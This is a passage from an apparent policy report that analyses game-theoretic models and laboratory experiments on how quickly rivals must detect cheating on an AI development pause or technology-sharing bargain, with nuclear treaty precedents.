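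In the standard repeated game, the parties face the same choices and payoffs in every period. If they punish by racing for two periods, they lose two periods of cooperation and can then return to exactly the same agreement. But in a technology race, each side keeps what it discovers during the punishment.

In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the bargain works only at a gap of 2. Suppose a false alarm starts a two-period race from that gap. The leader has about an 8 per cent chance of making the decisive discovery before the race is due to end. Otherwise, the gap at that point will be one of the following.

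| Gap after the race | Probability | Can the bargain resume? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 33% | No, the laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | 39% | Yes |
| 3 | 24% | Only if the leader first hands over one unit |
| 4 | 5% | No, the leader would have to hand over too much |

A punishment meant to last two periods thus has more than a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent. The leader is also only barely willing to repair a gap of 3, because handing over the unit makes it just 0.8 better off than continuing to race. A short race is less dangerous when the bargain works at several gaps. If it works at only one, the parties have to treat any punishment race as possibly permanent, and false alarms do almost as much harm as under a grim trigger.

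Punishment also cannot take back what the laggard has already received. Ikle distinguished measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. A return to racing does not even restore that situation, because a laggard that cheats after five deliveries races with five units from the leader that it would not otherwise have had.

The standard repeated game also fits poorly because it assumes that cheating brings a limited gain and that the game then continues. In a technology race, one undetected breakthrough may end the game. Suppose that each period of cheating in the original example has some chance of producing a breakthrough worth 100 to the cheat, five times the value of the whole agreement, and that punishment after a breakthrough comes too late. With permanent punishment and no false alarms, a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough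 raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 2.6 to 6.7 per cent, and a 4 per cent chance raises it to 19.4 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, even certain detection at the end of the period does not deter cheating, because the other side would need to find out before the breakthrough.

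## Formal models: how quickly a violation must be found

A threat to resume racing deters a cheat only if the other side discovers the violation within the response window, the period in which it can still respond effectively. Suppose a laggard would need 12 months of secret work to overtake a leader that has paused, and the leader would need two months to restart its programme. The leader then has ten months to discover the violation, and even conclusive evidence would come too late after that.

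Arms-control officials have long treated timing as a separate requirement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan cites a 1989 American government assessment of verification under START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons then being negotiated. The assessment distinguished collecting information from judging how much a violation mattered and from having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the idea to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, and calculates how long the pause can last. One such proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

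### A game with a response window

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the laggard accepts or refuses. If the laggard refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays its share of the monitoring and then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. When only one advances, the monitoring may reveal this within the response window. If it does, the other country chooses whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

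| Outcome for a country, before the cost of monitoring | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects half the value of sole control, or 2, if both pause or both advance. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

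A country that discovers a breakout in time prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is credible. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is P, cheating is worth 1.0P + 3.2(1 − P) on average. This is no more than the 2.5 from complying if P is at least 32 per cent.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the window. Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a continuing violation, in findings per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

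m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 to deter a violation, even though monitoring at that level would take 31 months on average to uncover one.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, so m can be at most 0.056. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the 1.5 gain, and the countries race instead. Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window.

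Gan's game requires a much higher chance of detection than the 2.6 per cent that was enough in the earlier repeated game without false alarms. In the repeated game, a cheat risked a long and valuable future for a small immediate gain. In Gan's game, the countries make one decision with large consequences, and a cheat stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

If monitoring were just good enough to deter a breakout, a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. With a 12-month window and the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, 51 per cent of attempts would still succeed. Reducing this to 10 per cent would require m to be about 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

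If both governments calculate correctly, neither attempts a breakout and the low rate of interception does no harm. But a government might think its secret programme has only a 20 per cent chance of discovery, in which case it would expect a payoff of about 2.8 from cheating and would try it. The monitoring side might also underestimate the temptation. If a successful breakout were worth 4.2 to the rival instead of 3.2, the chance of timely discovery would have to be 53 per cent to deter an attempt. A country that considers a successful breakout intolerable therefore needs far more monitoring than Gan's condition requires, and may be unable to get its rival to pay for it.

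### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In Gan's scenario, the laggard starts the pause six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up. At first, most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's knowledge, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It therefore learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, and must close the rest mainly through its own, slower research.

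The countries stop developing more capable AI during the pause, but they continue to install computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario. Because of diminishing returns, the speed at which they could do research doubles only every 12 months. A laggard that started cheating two years into the pause could therefore do research four times as fast as one that cheated at the start. The visible gap in capability would be the same in both cases, but the leader would have less than half as long to respond to the later violation.

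| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Longest average time to a finding that still deters (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer worthwhile at month 24. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Both countries would refuse to renew the pause after that, although enough monitoring could still deter cheating.

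A treaty with a fixed detection deadline could fail in the same way. Suppose inspectors must find any violation within a year, which is the length of the window on the first day. If a laggard starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the laggard overtook the leader more than a month earlier. Gan suggests that a long agreement should shorten its deadline over time or schedule an earlier restart.

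### What moves the limit

Gan varies the inputs one at a time, with these results:

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the pause can continue |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
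| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

The game applies only until month 31.8 of the pause. Gan assumes the pause is planned to last 36 months, and a rival that began cheating after month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

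Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer without making a breakout faster. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests this research would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. Reducing the game's 10 per cent risk by that much raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

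The closer two rivals are, the less time there is to find a violation. A laggard that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between such rivals possible, at least at the start. When two countries are equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout must gain a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the pause can last until month 12.4.

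Stafford and Trager's sharing bargain also fails between near rivals in the worked example, because a laggard one discovery behind has a good chance of winning and so prefers to race openly. In Gan's game, by contrast, both countries would prefer the pause to an open race, but neither would have long enough to catch the other cheating.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan invented the national payoffs and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The speed of AI progress, the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The monitoring cost is also an assumption, and it covers only resources, not the secrets that inspection might expose. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust because it requires only that the laggard's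 research capacity keeps growing while both countries' AI stays the same.

Even so, the response window matters only if being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss, for example because the cheat can use its lead for coercion. In Gan's simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If only the final milestone counts, this laggard's breakout is not decisive.

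The game also simplifies what happens after cheating begins. Every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms. A timely response fully restores an even contest, and a cheat cannot stop and hide its programme again. The game leaves out disasters and discounting during the breakout, which makes its dates later, but it also omits repeated renewals, which Gan notes might make cooperation easier. The main example also fixes the window against a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and a leader that gains 12 months of full-speed progress wins a decisive advantage, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

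A more dangerous race can weaken the agreement as well as strengthen it. In the game, if the chance of catastrophe in a two-country race rose from 40 per cent to more than about 53 per cent, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join the race. Its threat to race would then be empty, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Gan finds this problem with the simulation's risks, under which a race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. With a risk of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the countries would abandon it almost immediately.

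### The longest delay that mutual restraint can survive

In Gan's model, monitoring finds a violation at a random time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies a fixed delay instead. Two AI firms develop models internally, and each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, L units of time later. A violation is always discovered, but by then the firm that cheated has built up a lead.

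Safety research advances at speed g, and a firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. Firms that "pace" develop at speed g, so they never get ahead of safety research and face no risk of disaster. A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) per unit of time, so α measures what it gains from its own progress and β what it loses from its rival's. The discount rate is r. Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant h whenever the more advanced deployed model is ahead of safety research.

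Fudenberg and Koh's three regions of risk then have simple boundaries. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, however short the delay. If h is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last however long the delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices. Between the two boundaries, pacing can last only if L is no longer than a limit, L*.

To find L*, they compare two payoffs. Permanent pacing is worth

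P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

A firm that cheats earns more while its rival is still pacing, and then both race. With a constant risk, its payoff is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / [k + β(1 − g)], where k = r − α + βg + h

The first term covers the time before the rival discovers the cheating, and the second covers the race that follows. L* is the delay at which B(L) equals P. Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, pacing is worth 0.4, and the equation reduces to

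L* = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] / (1.5 + h)

| Risk of disaster, h | Longest delay at which pacing can last, L* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

During the delay, the cheat gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both firms race at the same top speed afterwards. This lead makes the cheat's later profits higher than in a level race, by about 10 per cent at L = 0.20 and about 36 per cent at L = 0.61. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, and only a greater fear of disaster can offset the extra profit.

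How long these delays are in calendar time depends on the length of the model's time unit. If the discount rate of 3 per unit corresponds to 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years, and delays of 0.20 and 0.61 are about two and six years. But a firm's own progress at full speed then raises its profits by only about 20 per cent a year. If everything moved ten times faster, one unit would be one year and the delays would be about 10 and 32 weeks.

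Fudenberg and Koh show that mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium for every delay in this version of the model, meaning that neither firm gains by pacing while its rival races. Shorter delays therefore make mutual pacing possible but do not ensure it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator.

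A very high risk makes restraint easy in this model, but it can destroy the threat in Gan's. The models differ in how much danger a country brings on itself by cheating. In Gan's game, a country that advances alone faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, which it is willing to accept for sole control. If that chance were above 34 per cent, with the other values unchanged, a breakout would be worth less than a mutual pause, and the game would become a trust dilemma, in which a country cheats only if it expects its rival to cheat. The danger of a lone breakout therefore matters more for monitoring than the danger of a race.

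### When faster detection encourages waiting

In the models discussed so far, quicker discovery either helps or makes no difference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds an exception. In its model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop, and stopping is irreversible. The risk of disaster disappears once both have stopped. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

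If each firm knows the other is rational, faster news helps. When news is very slow, there is an equilibrium in which they race until disaster, because a firm that stops first is exposed for too long before its rival follows. If an additional condition on profits and risk holds, fast enough news ensures that they eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still go too far because each wants to stop second, but the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

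The exception arises when each firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the firms agree to stop together on a known date, a suspicious firm could continue past that date and stop only after confirming that its rival had stopped. Faster news makes waiting more attractive, because the firm spends less time in danger before it finds out. But faster news also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the news already is.

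In one of their examples, the technology causes a disaster after one unit of time on average if development continues. Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09 to 1, a probability of about 8 per cent. Their formulas give these expected payoffs, measured in multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Stop together as agreed | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope | Race on |
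|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a long delay, an agreement to stop together can hold, because waiting for proof is worth slightly less than keeping the agreement. When the average delay is 1, each firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is also worse than racing, so neither firm ever stops. When the delay falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh put the harmful range between detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79 (average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56).

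Better monitoring can thus destroy an agreement before further improvement makes restraint possible again. This happens only when distrust is considerable. In this example, faster news never rules out stopping if the odds are above about 0.13. Even instant news does not overcome severe distrust, since at odds of 0.09 the result still allows up to a 30 per cent chance that two rational firms race until disaster.

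In this model, monitoring detects compliance rather than violations, and a firm that has stopped cannot threaten to start again. The model therefore fits the beginning of an agreement better than its later stages. A laggard that has promised to close its laboratories on a certain date might keep them open until it confirms that the leader has begun to comply, and the leader might delay for the same reason.

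### When rivals learn how close they are

Inspectors who check whether a country is complying may also reveal how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues show how this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states divide their capability between performance, which helps win the race, and safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the more capability it has put into safety, the less likely it is to cause a disaster. Complete safety requires one unit of capability.

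In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a state dislikes losing to its rival. If η is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 units ahead chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 0.09 it is 90 per cent. A leader that did not know how close its rival was would base its safety level on its own capability, and a highly capable one would be more cautious.

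Whether this makes openness harmful depends on how decisive small advantages are. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with η = 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when their measure of decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. At 6, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below 6, luck matters more, so a state gains little by cutting safety, and the benefit of discovering that rivals are far apart outweighs the harm of openness.

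Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried and launched its own four months later. Secrecy did more harm in the missile race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible but do not test the model, which has no direct measure of decisiveness for either race.

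Knowing that a rival is close is dangerous mainly if the restraint agreement collapses. While the agreement holds, that knowledge need not lead either side to cut back on safety. But years of inspection could leave both governments certain that they were nearly level, and a race that began then would be the most dangerous kind in this model. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting only whether each side had complied, if they could establish that without disclosing either side's capabilities.

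### Adding technology in exchange for restraint

None of these four models lets a leader give technology in exchange for restraint. In Gan's model, a laggard keeps absorbing the leader's knowledge only if it cheats, so the knowledge does not reward restraint. The models therefore show how quickly the parties must discover cheating on a pause, but not how much longer discovery could take if the leader also gave technology to a laggard that complied.

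A sharing bargain would change the response window because the leader continues its research, so a cheating laggard must overtake a rival that is still advancing. In Gan's calibration, the laggard's own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. A leader that devoted even 0.86 per cent of its computing power to improving its AI would never fall behind this laggard, so its response window would in effect be unlimited. A laggard would be much more dangerous if it had as much computing power as the leader, or if the technology it received made its research faster.

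Transferring technology could also help sustain a mutual pause. As a rough extension of Gan's game, suppose the leader makes a transfer that raises the laggard's payoff by 0.2 and lowers its own by the same amount, but only if both countries complete the pause. Complying would then be worth 2.7 to the laggard and 2.3 to the leader. The critical window for a breakout by the laggard would fall from 6.89 to about 5.4 months, and the pause could last until about month 26 instead of 18.9. A transfer of 0.3 would be too large, because the monitoring the leader was willing to fund would no longer deter the leader from breaking out.

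The timing of the transfer matters as much as its size. If the laggard receives the same 0.2 during the pause and keeps it even when its cheating succeeds, a breakout is worth 3.4 to it instead of 3.2. The pause can then last only until just before month 18, slightly earlier than with no transfer. Making the transfer when the pause is complete avoids this problem, but it gives the leader a reason to break its promise, since the laggard has by then already provided the restraint the leader wanted in return.

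## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under poor monitoring

Models of restraint agreements assume that rivals work out the best response to every signal and carry it out. Economists have tested how people respond by paying students to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, a random draw decides whether the same two players play another. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor, because players earn later payoffs only if the game continues. When a game ends, the players start a new one with different partners.

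### Cooperation as the signal gets noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the main sessions, each game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative partner got 28, and the partner got 15. A point was worth 1.7 cents, and players took home between $20 and $37.

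Players saw a shared number rather than each other's choices. The number included random noise and averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had cheated. A player might treat any number below 19 as a sign of cheating. The first column of the table shows how often the number would fall below 19 when one player had cheated and when neither had. The other columns use a scale on which constant cheating is 0 and constant cooperation is 100.

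| Noise | Alarm after one player cheats / after nobody cheats | Highest payoff in a symmetric equilibrium | Average payoff of the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100 | 84.5 |
| Low | 82% / 18% | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Medium | 61% / 39% | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| High | 55% / 45% | 0 | 46.7 |
| No signal at all | – | 0 | 27.0 |

Payoffs fell as noise increased, but less steeply than the theory predicts. Players with good information earned less than they could have, while players with poor information earned more than any symmetric equilibrium allows. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that random mistakes could explain both gaps, since a mistake lowers payoffs for a pair that is cooperating and raises them for a pair that is not.

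The high-noise result is weak evidence that an agreement can survive with almost no monitoring. Another group of players changed partners after every round, so they had no future together to protect, yet they still averaged 41.8, which was not significantly different from the high-noise group. Players also behaved more as the theory predicts as they gained experience. Payoffs rose over the session in the three treatments where cooperation can be an equilibrium and fell in the others. In the last game, 85 per cent of players in those three treatments opened by cooperating, compared with 41 per cent in the others.

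Few of these players seem to have used a grim trigger. In most treatments, the rule that best fitted their choices was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cut-off and cheat if it was below. With noisy signals, the number from two rounds earlier had no significant effect on their choices. A bad signal could therefore start a punishment at once, and the next good signal could end it.

### Excusing the first violation

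Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), added random errors to players' actions rather than to the signals players received. They recruited 384 people at a Harvard laboratory and gave each game a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. In most sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but saw only their partner's final action. They were like a government that detects a violation but cannot tell whether the rival's leaders ordered it.

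A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and players earned $22 on average, including a $10 show-up fee. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| Benefit to the partner | Choices reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Players who still cooperated after a partner's first violation | Players who returned to cooperation after punishing |
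|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper's text and its table disagree about the rate of leniency when the benefit is 3.)

When the benefit was 3, players who both cooperated gained only 1 point each per round. That would have been enough to sustain cooperation under perfect monitoring, because a player who cheated would gain 2 points once and risk future gains worth 7. With one choice in eight going wrong, constant cheating is the only equilibrium, and it was also the most common and most profitable strategy in those sessions.

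At the higher benefit levels, cooperation can be an equilibrium despite the errors, and most players excused a first violation. They were much more willing to excuse it when they knew that errors happened. In a later questionnaire, many wrote that they had assumed the first violation was a mistake.

Fudenberg and colleagues then compared each player's choices with 20 candidate strategies and estimated how common each strategy was. With a benefit of 8 and one choice in eight reversed, about 57 per cent of players waited for two or three bad rounds in a row before punishing. Another 23 per cent always cheated, 6 per cent always cooperated, and only 4 per cent used a grim trigger. Against this mix of opponents, a grim trigger would have earned about 24 points per game. "Tit for two tats", which punishes only after two violations in a row, would have earned about 30, and constant cheating would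 have earned 21.

Tit for two tats can be exploited, however. If everybody used it, a player could profit by cheating every other round. Even against the opponents in the experiment, some strategies that open by cheating and then turn cooperative would have earned more than any strategy in use, by 5.3 per cent when the benefit was 4 and by 0.2 per cent when it was 8. No measurable share of players found these strategies, perhaps because there was so little to gain. A government with years to study its rival's habits would be more likely to find them.

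FORRT's replication atlas lists one repetition of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, from a 2016 project by Camerer and colleagues, and records it as successful.

### When players see different signals

In theory, restraint is hardest to sustain when each side has its own evidence. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019) by keeping the game the same and changing only what players saw. Their 2015 working paper describes 206 subjects at New York University, who earned $33 on average. After each round, there was a 90 per cent chance of another. On average, a player got 42.2 points if both cooperated, 19.8 if both cheated, 50.2 for cheating a cooperative partner and 11.8 for cooperating with a partner who cheated.

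One group saw their partners' choices exactly. A second group saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third group, the signals were wrong just as often, but each player saw only the signal about their partner.

| | Perfect monitoring | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
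| Cooperation just after cooperating and seeing a good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation just after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Players who used a grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Players who always cheated | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Players who waited for more than one bad signal | 33% | 48% | 51% |

The cooperation rates in the first two rows come from the last four games of each session, and the strategy shares are estimates. Players cooperated more with noisy public signals than with perfect monitoring, and as much with noisy private signals. In the published article, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that people change their strategies in ways that reduce the effect of noise. In the earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation fell steadily as noise increased, so the effect of a little noise may depend on its form.

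The results with private signals are directly relevant to rivals that rely on their own intelligence services. A player who expects the partner to cooperate has reason to ignore a bad private signal, but the students did not. Those who had just cooperated did so again 92 per cent of the time after a good signal and 47 per cent of the time after a bad one.

By a rough calculation, players who had just cooperated reacted to bad signals strongly enough to deter cheating. A cheat gained 8 points at once, and the partner's cooperation in the next round was worth 30.4 points. Cheating raised the chance of a bad signal from 10 to 90 per cent. If players reacted for one round only, a bad signal had to reduce cooperation by at least 8 / (0.9 × 0.8 × 30.4), or 37 percentage points, to deter cheating. Averaged over all players, including those who always cheated, the drop was only about 30 percentage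 points, so a cheat who did not know what kind of partner it faced had less to fear.

Deterrence requires a stronger reaction when signals are less accurate. If the signals in this game were wrong 30 per cent of the time, the drop would have to be 73 points. Aoyagi and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which people instead reacted less to private signals when those signals were less accurate. It is sensible to give doubtful evidence less weight, but doing so weakens deterrence where monitoring is poorest.

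Cooperation with private information also seems to depend on having a single partner. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), players in groups of 6 or 14 changed partners every round and saw only what happened in their own pair. They did not sustain cooperation, even in groups small enough for it to be possible in theory. An agreement among several states could have the same problem if each state saw only part of what the others did.

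### Late information and corrected mistakes

Delayed information made no significant difference in the one direct comparison that Aoyagi and Fréchette describe, although a model with a response window implies that late news of a violation weakens restraint. In that experiment, Cason and Khan (1999) had people contribute to a common fund and gave some groups accurate but delayed information about past contributions. The game had a fixed number of rounds, though, and the paper does not specify what players knew about the game's length. Players also could not use the delay to win a lasting advantage, as a cheat in a technology race might.

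A quick reaction can be a disadvantage when the evidence is noisy. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had players run competing firms, choose how much to produce and observe only a noisy price. They varied how long a player had to wait before changing output. A short wait should help cooperation, because a cheater profits for less time before the others respond. With noisy prices, this benefit disappeared. Bigoni and colleagues had expected players who could react quickly to punish after too few signals, which would offset the benefit. Parties to an AI agreement would also have to choose between collecting more evidence and responding in time.

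Correcting false alarms afterwards may help too. Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally falsified the payoffs that players saw. Players cooperated more when they later learned about the falsified figures than when they were never told. This gives some support to confidential forums in which governments can explain suspicious events, although a government's explanation is less trustworthy than an experimenter's.

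### What leniency would do to a sharing bargain

In Stafford and Trager's model, one detected violation ends the bargain. In the noisy sessions run by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Aoyagi and colleagues, no more than 14 per cent of players followed this rule. Most of those who cooperated either waited for more evidence or gave their partner another chance.

Such leniency protects an agreement that both sides are keeping. If false alarms occur in 5 per cent of periods, waiting for two alarms in a row before ending the agreement raises its chance of lasting 25 periods from 28 to 94 per cent. But a rival that knew the rule could cheat every other period and be caught only when a false alarm came right before or after a true one.

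The effect is worse in Stafford and Trager's worked example, where only the risk of exposure by an accident can deter secret research. If the leader excuses the first accident as a mistake, the laggard can work in secret until that accident and comply afterwards. Each period of secret research brings the laggard a net gain of about 1.9 before any punishment, so it gains from this plan however likely an accident is. A leader that treated its rival as the students treated their partners would make the bargain unworkable in this example.

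### Why governments may behave differently

Misplaced leniency cost the students only a few cents, and the players in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. They also became less lenient when cooperation was worth little compared with the gain from cheating. If the same is true of governments, a large gain from cheating would make them quicker to punish, and false alarms would do more harm.

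The games also gave players no way to win outright by cheating. The random draw ended each game regardless of what the players did, and every round offered the same choices and payoffs, so a player who excused one violation could punish the next just as effectively. In a technology race, the excused violation might be the one that produces the decisive technology. Neither player started ahead or had any knowledge to share or withhold, so the experiments test how players react to poor evidence but not the exchange at the centre of the bargain.

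The players knew exactly how unreliable their information was, which no government knows about its intelligence on a rival's laboratories. They could also learn from one game to the next. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, average payoffs were almost the same at every noise level in the first game but clearly different by the third. Two governments negotiating over a decisive technology might get only one game. But governments could talk to each other, consult experts and investigate a suspicious signal before responding, whereas the students had to act on the signal alone.

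## The nuclear record: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea and Iran

Governments have had to respond to suspected cheating with far more at stake than the students in these experiments had. Their longest record of doing so involves nuclear weapons, where three agreements resemble a technology-sharing bargain: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

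The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements with North Korea and Iran all restrict access to the material for a bomb, which can be plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Centrifuges can enrich uranium until about 90 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, whereas most power stations need less than 5 per cent. The same plants can serve civilian or military purposes, so inspectors have to establish what a country does with the material.

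| | NPT (1968) | Agreed Framework (1994) | Iran deal (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laggard was to receive | Civilian nuclear technology | Fuel oil and two power reactors | Sanctions relief and some civilian nuclear cooperation |
| What it gave up | Nuclear weapons | Its plutonium programme | Most of its enrichment capacity, for 10 to 15 years |
| What inspectors could see | Mainly declared nuclear material | The frozen plutonium plants | Declared plants, centrifuge production and uranium supplies |
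| Who broke the terms | Several members, including Iraq and North Korea | North Korea in secret, while the United States was late with the reactors | The United States openly, then Iran openly |
| How others found out | Inspections, intelligence and a war | Intelligence on North Korean purchases | Public announcements |
| Did the laggard resume? | North Korea did, and left the treaty | Yes, within months | Yes, in steps from 2019 |

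### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sharing bargain

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. As Stafford and Trager recount, many of those states objected to a permanent division between five nuclear powers and everyone else, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade. The objectors insisted on guaranteed access to civilian technology, and in the second half of 1967 Washington and Moscow began to revise the draft. The United Nations General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968.

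The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out its bargain in two articles. Article III requires non-nuclear members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not building weapons, but inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

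Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations as an example of the Goldilocks effect, in which a bargain works only when the technological gap between the parties is moderate. The superpowers agreed to share civilian technology because several states could soon have built weapons. Most of the other states were far enough from a bomb to find help with nuclear energy more attractive than trying to build one.

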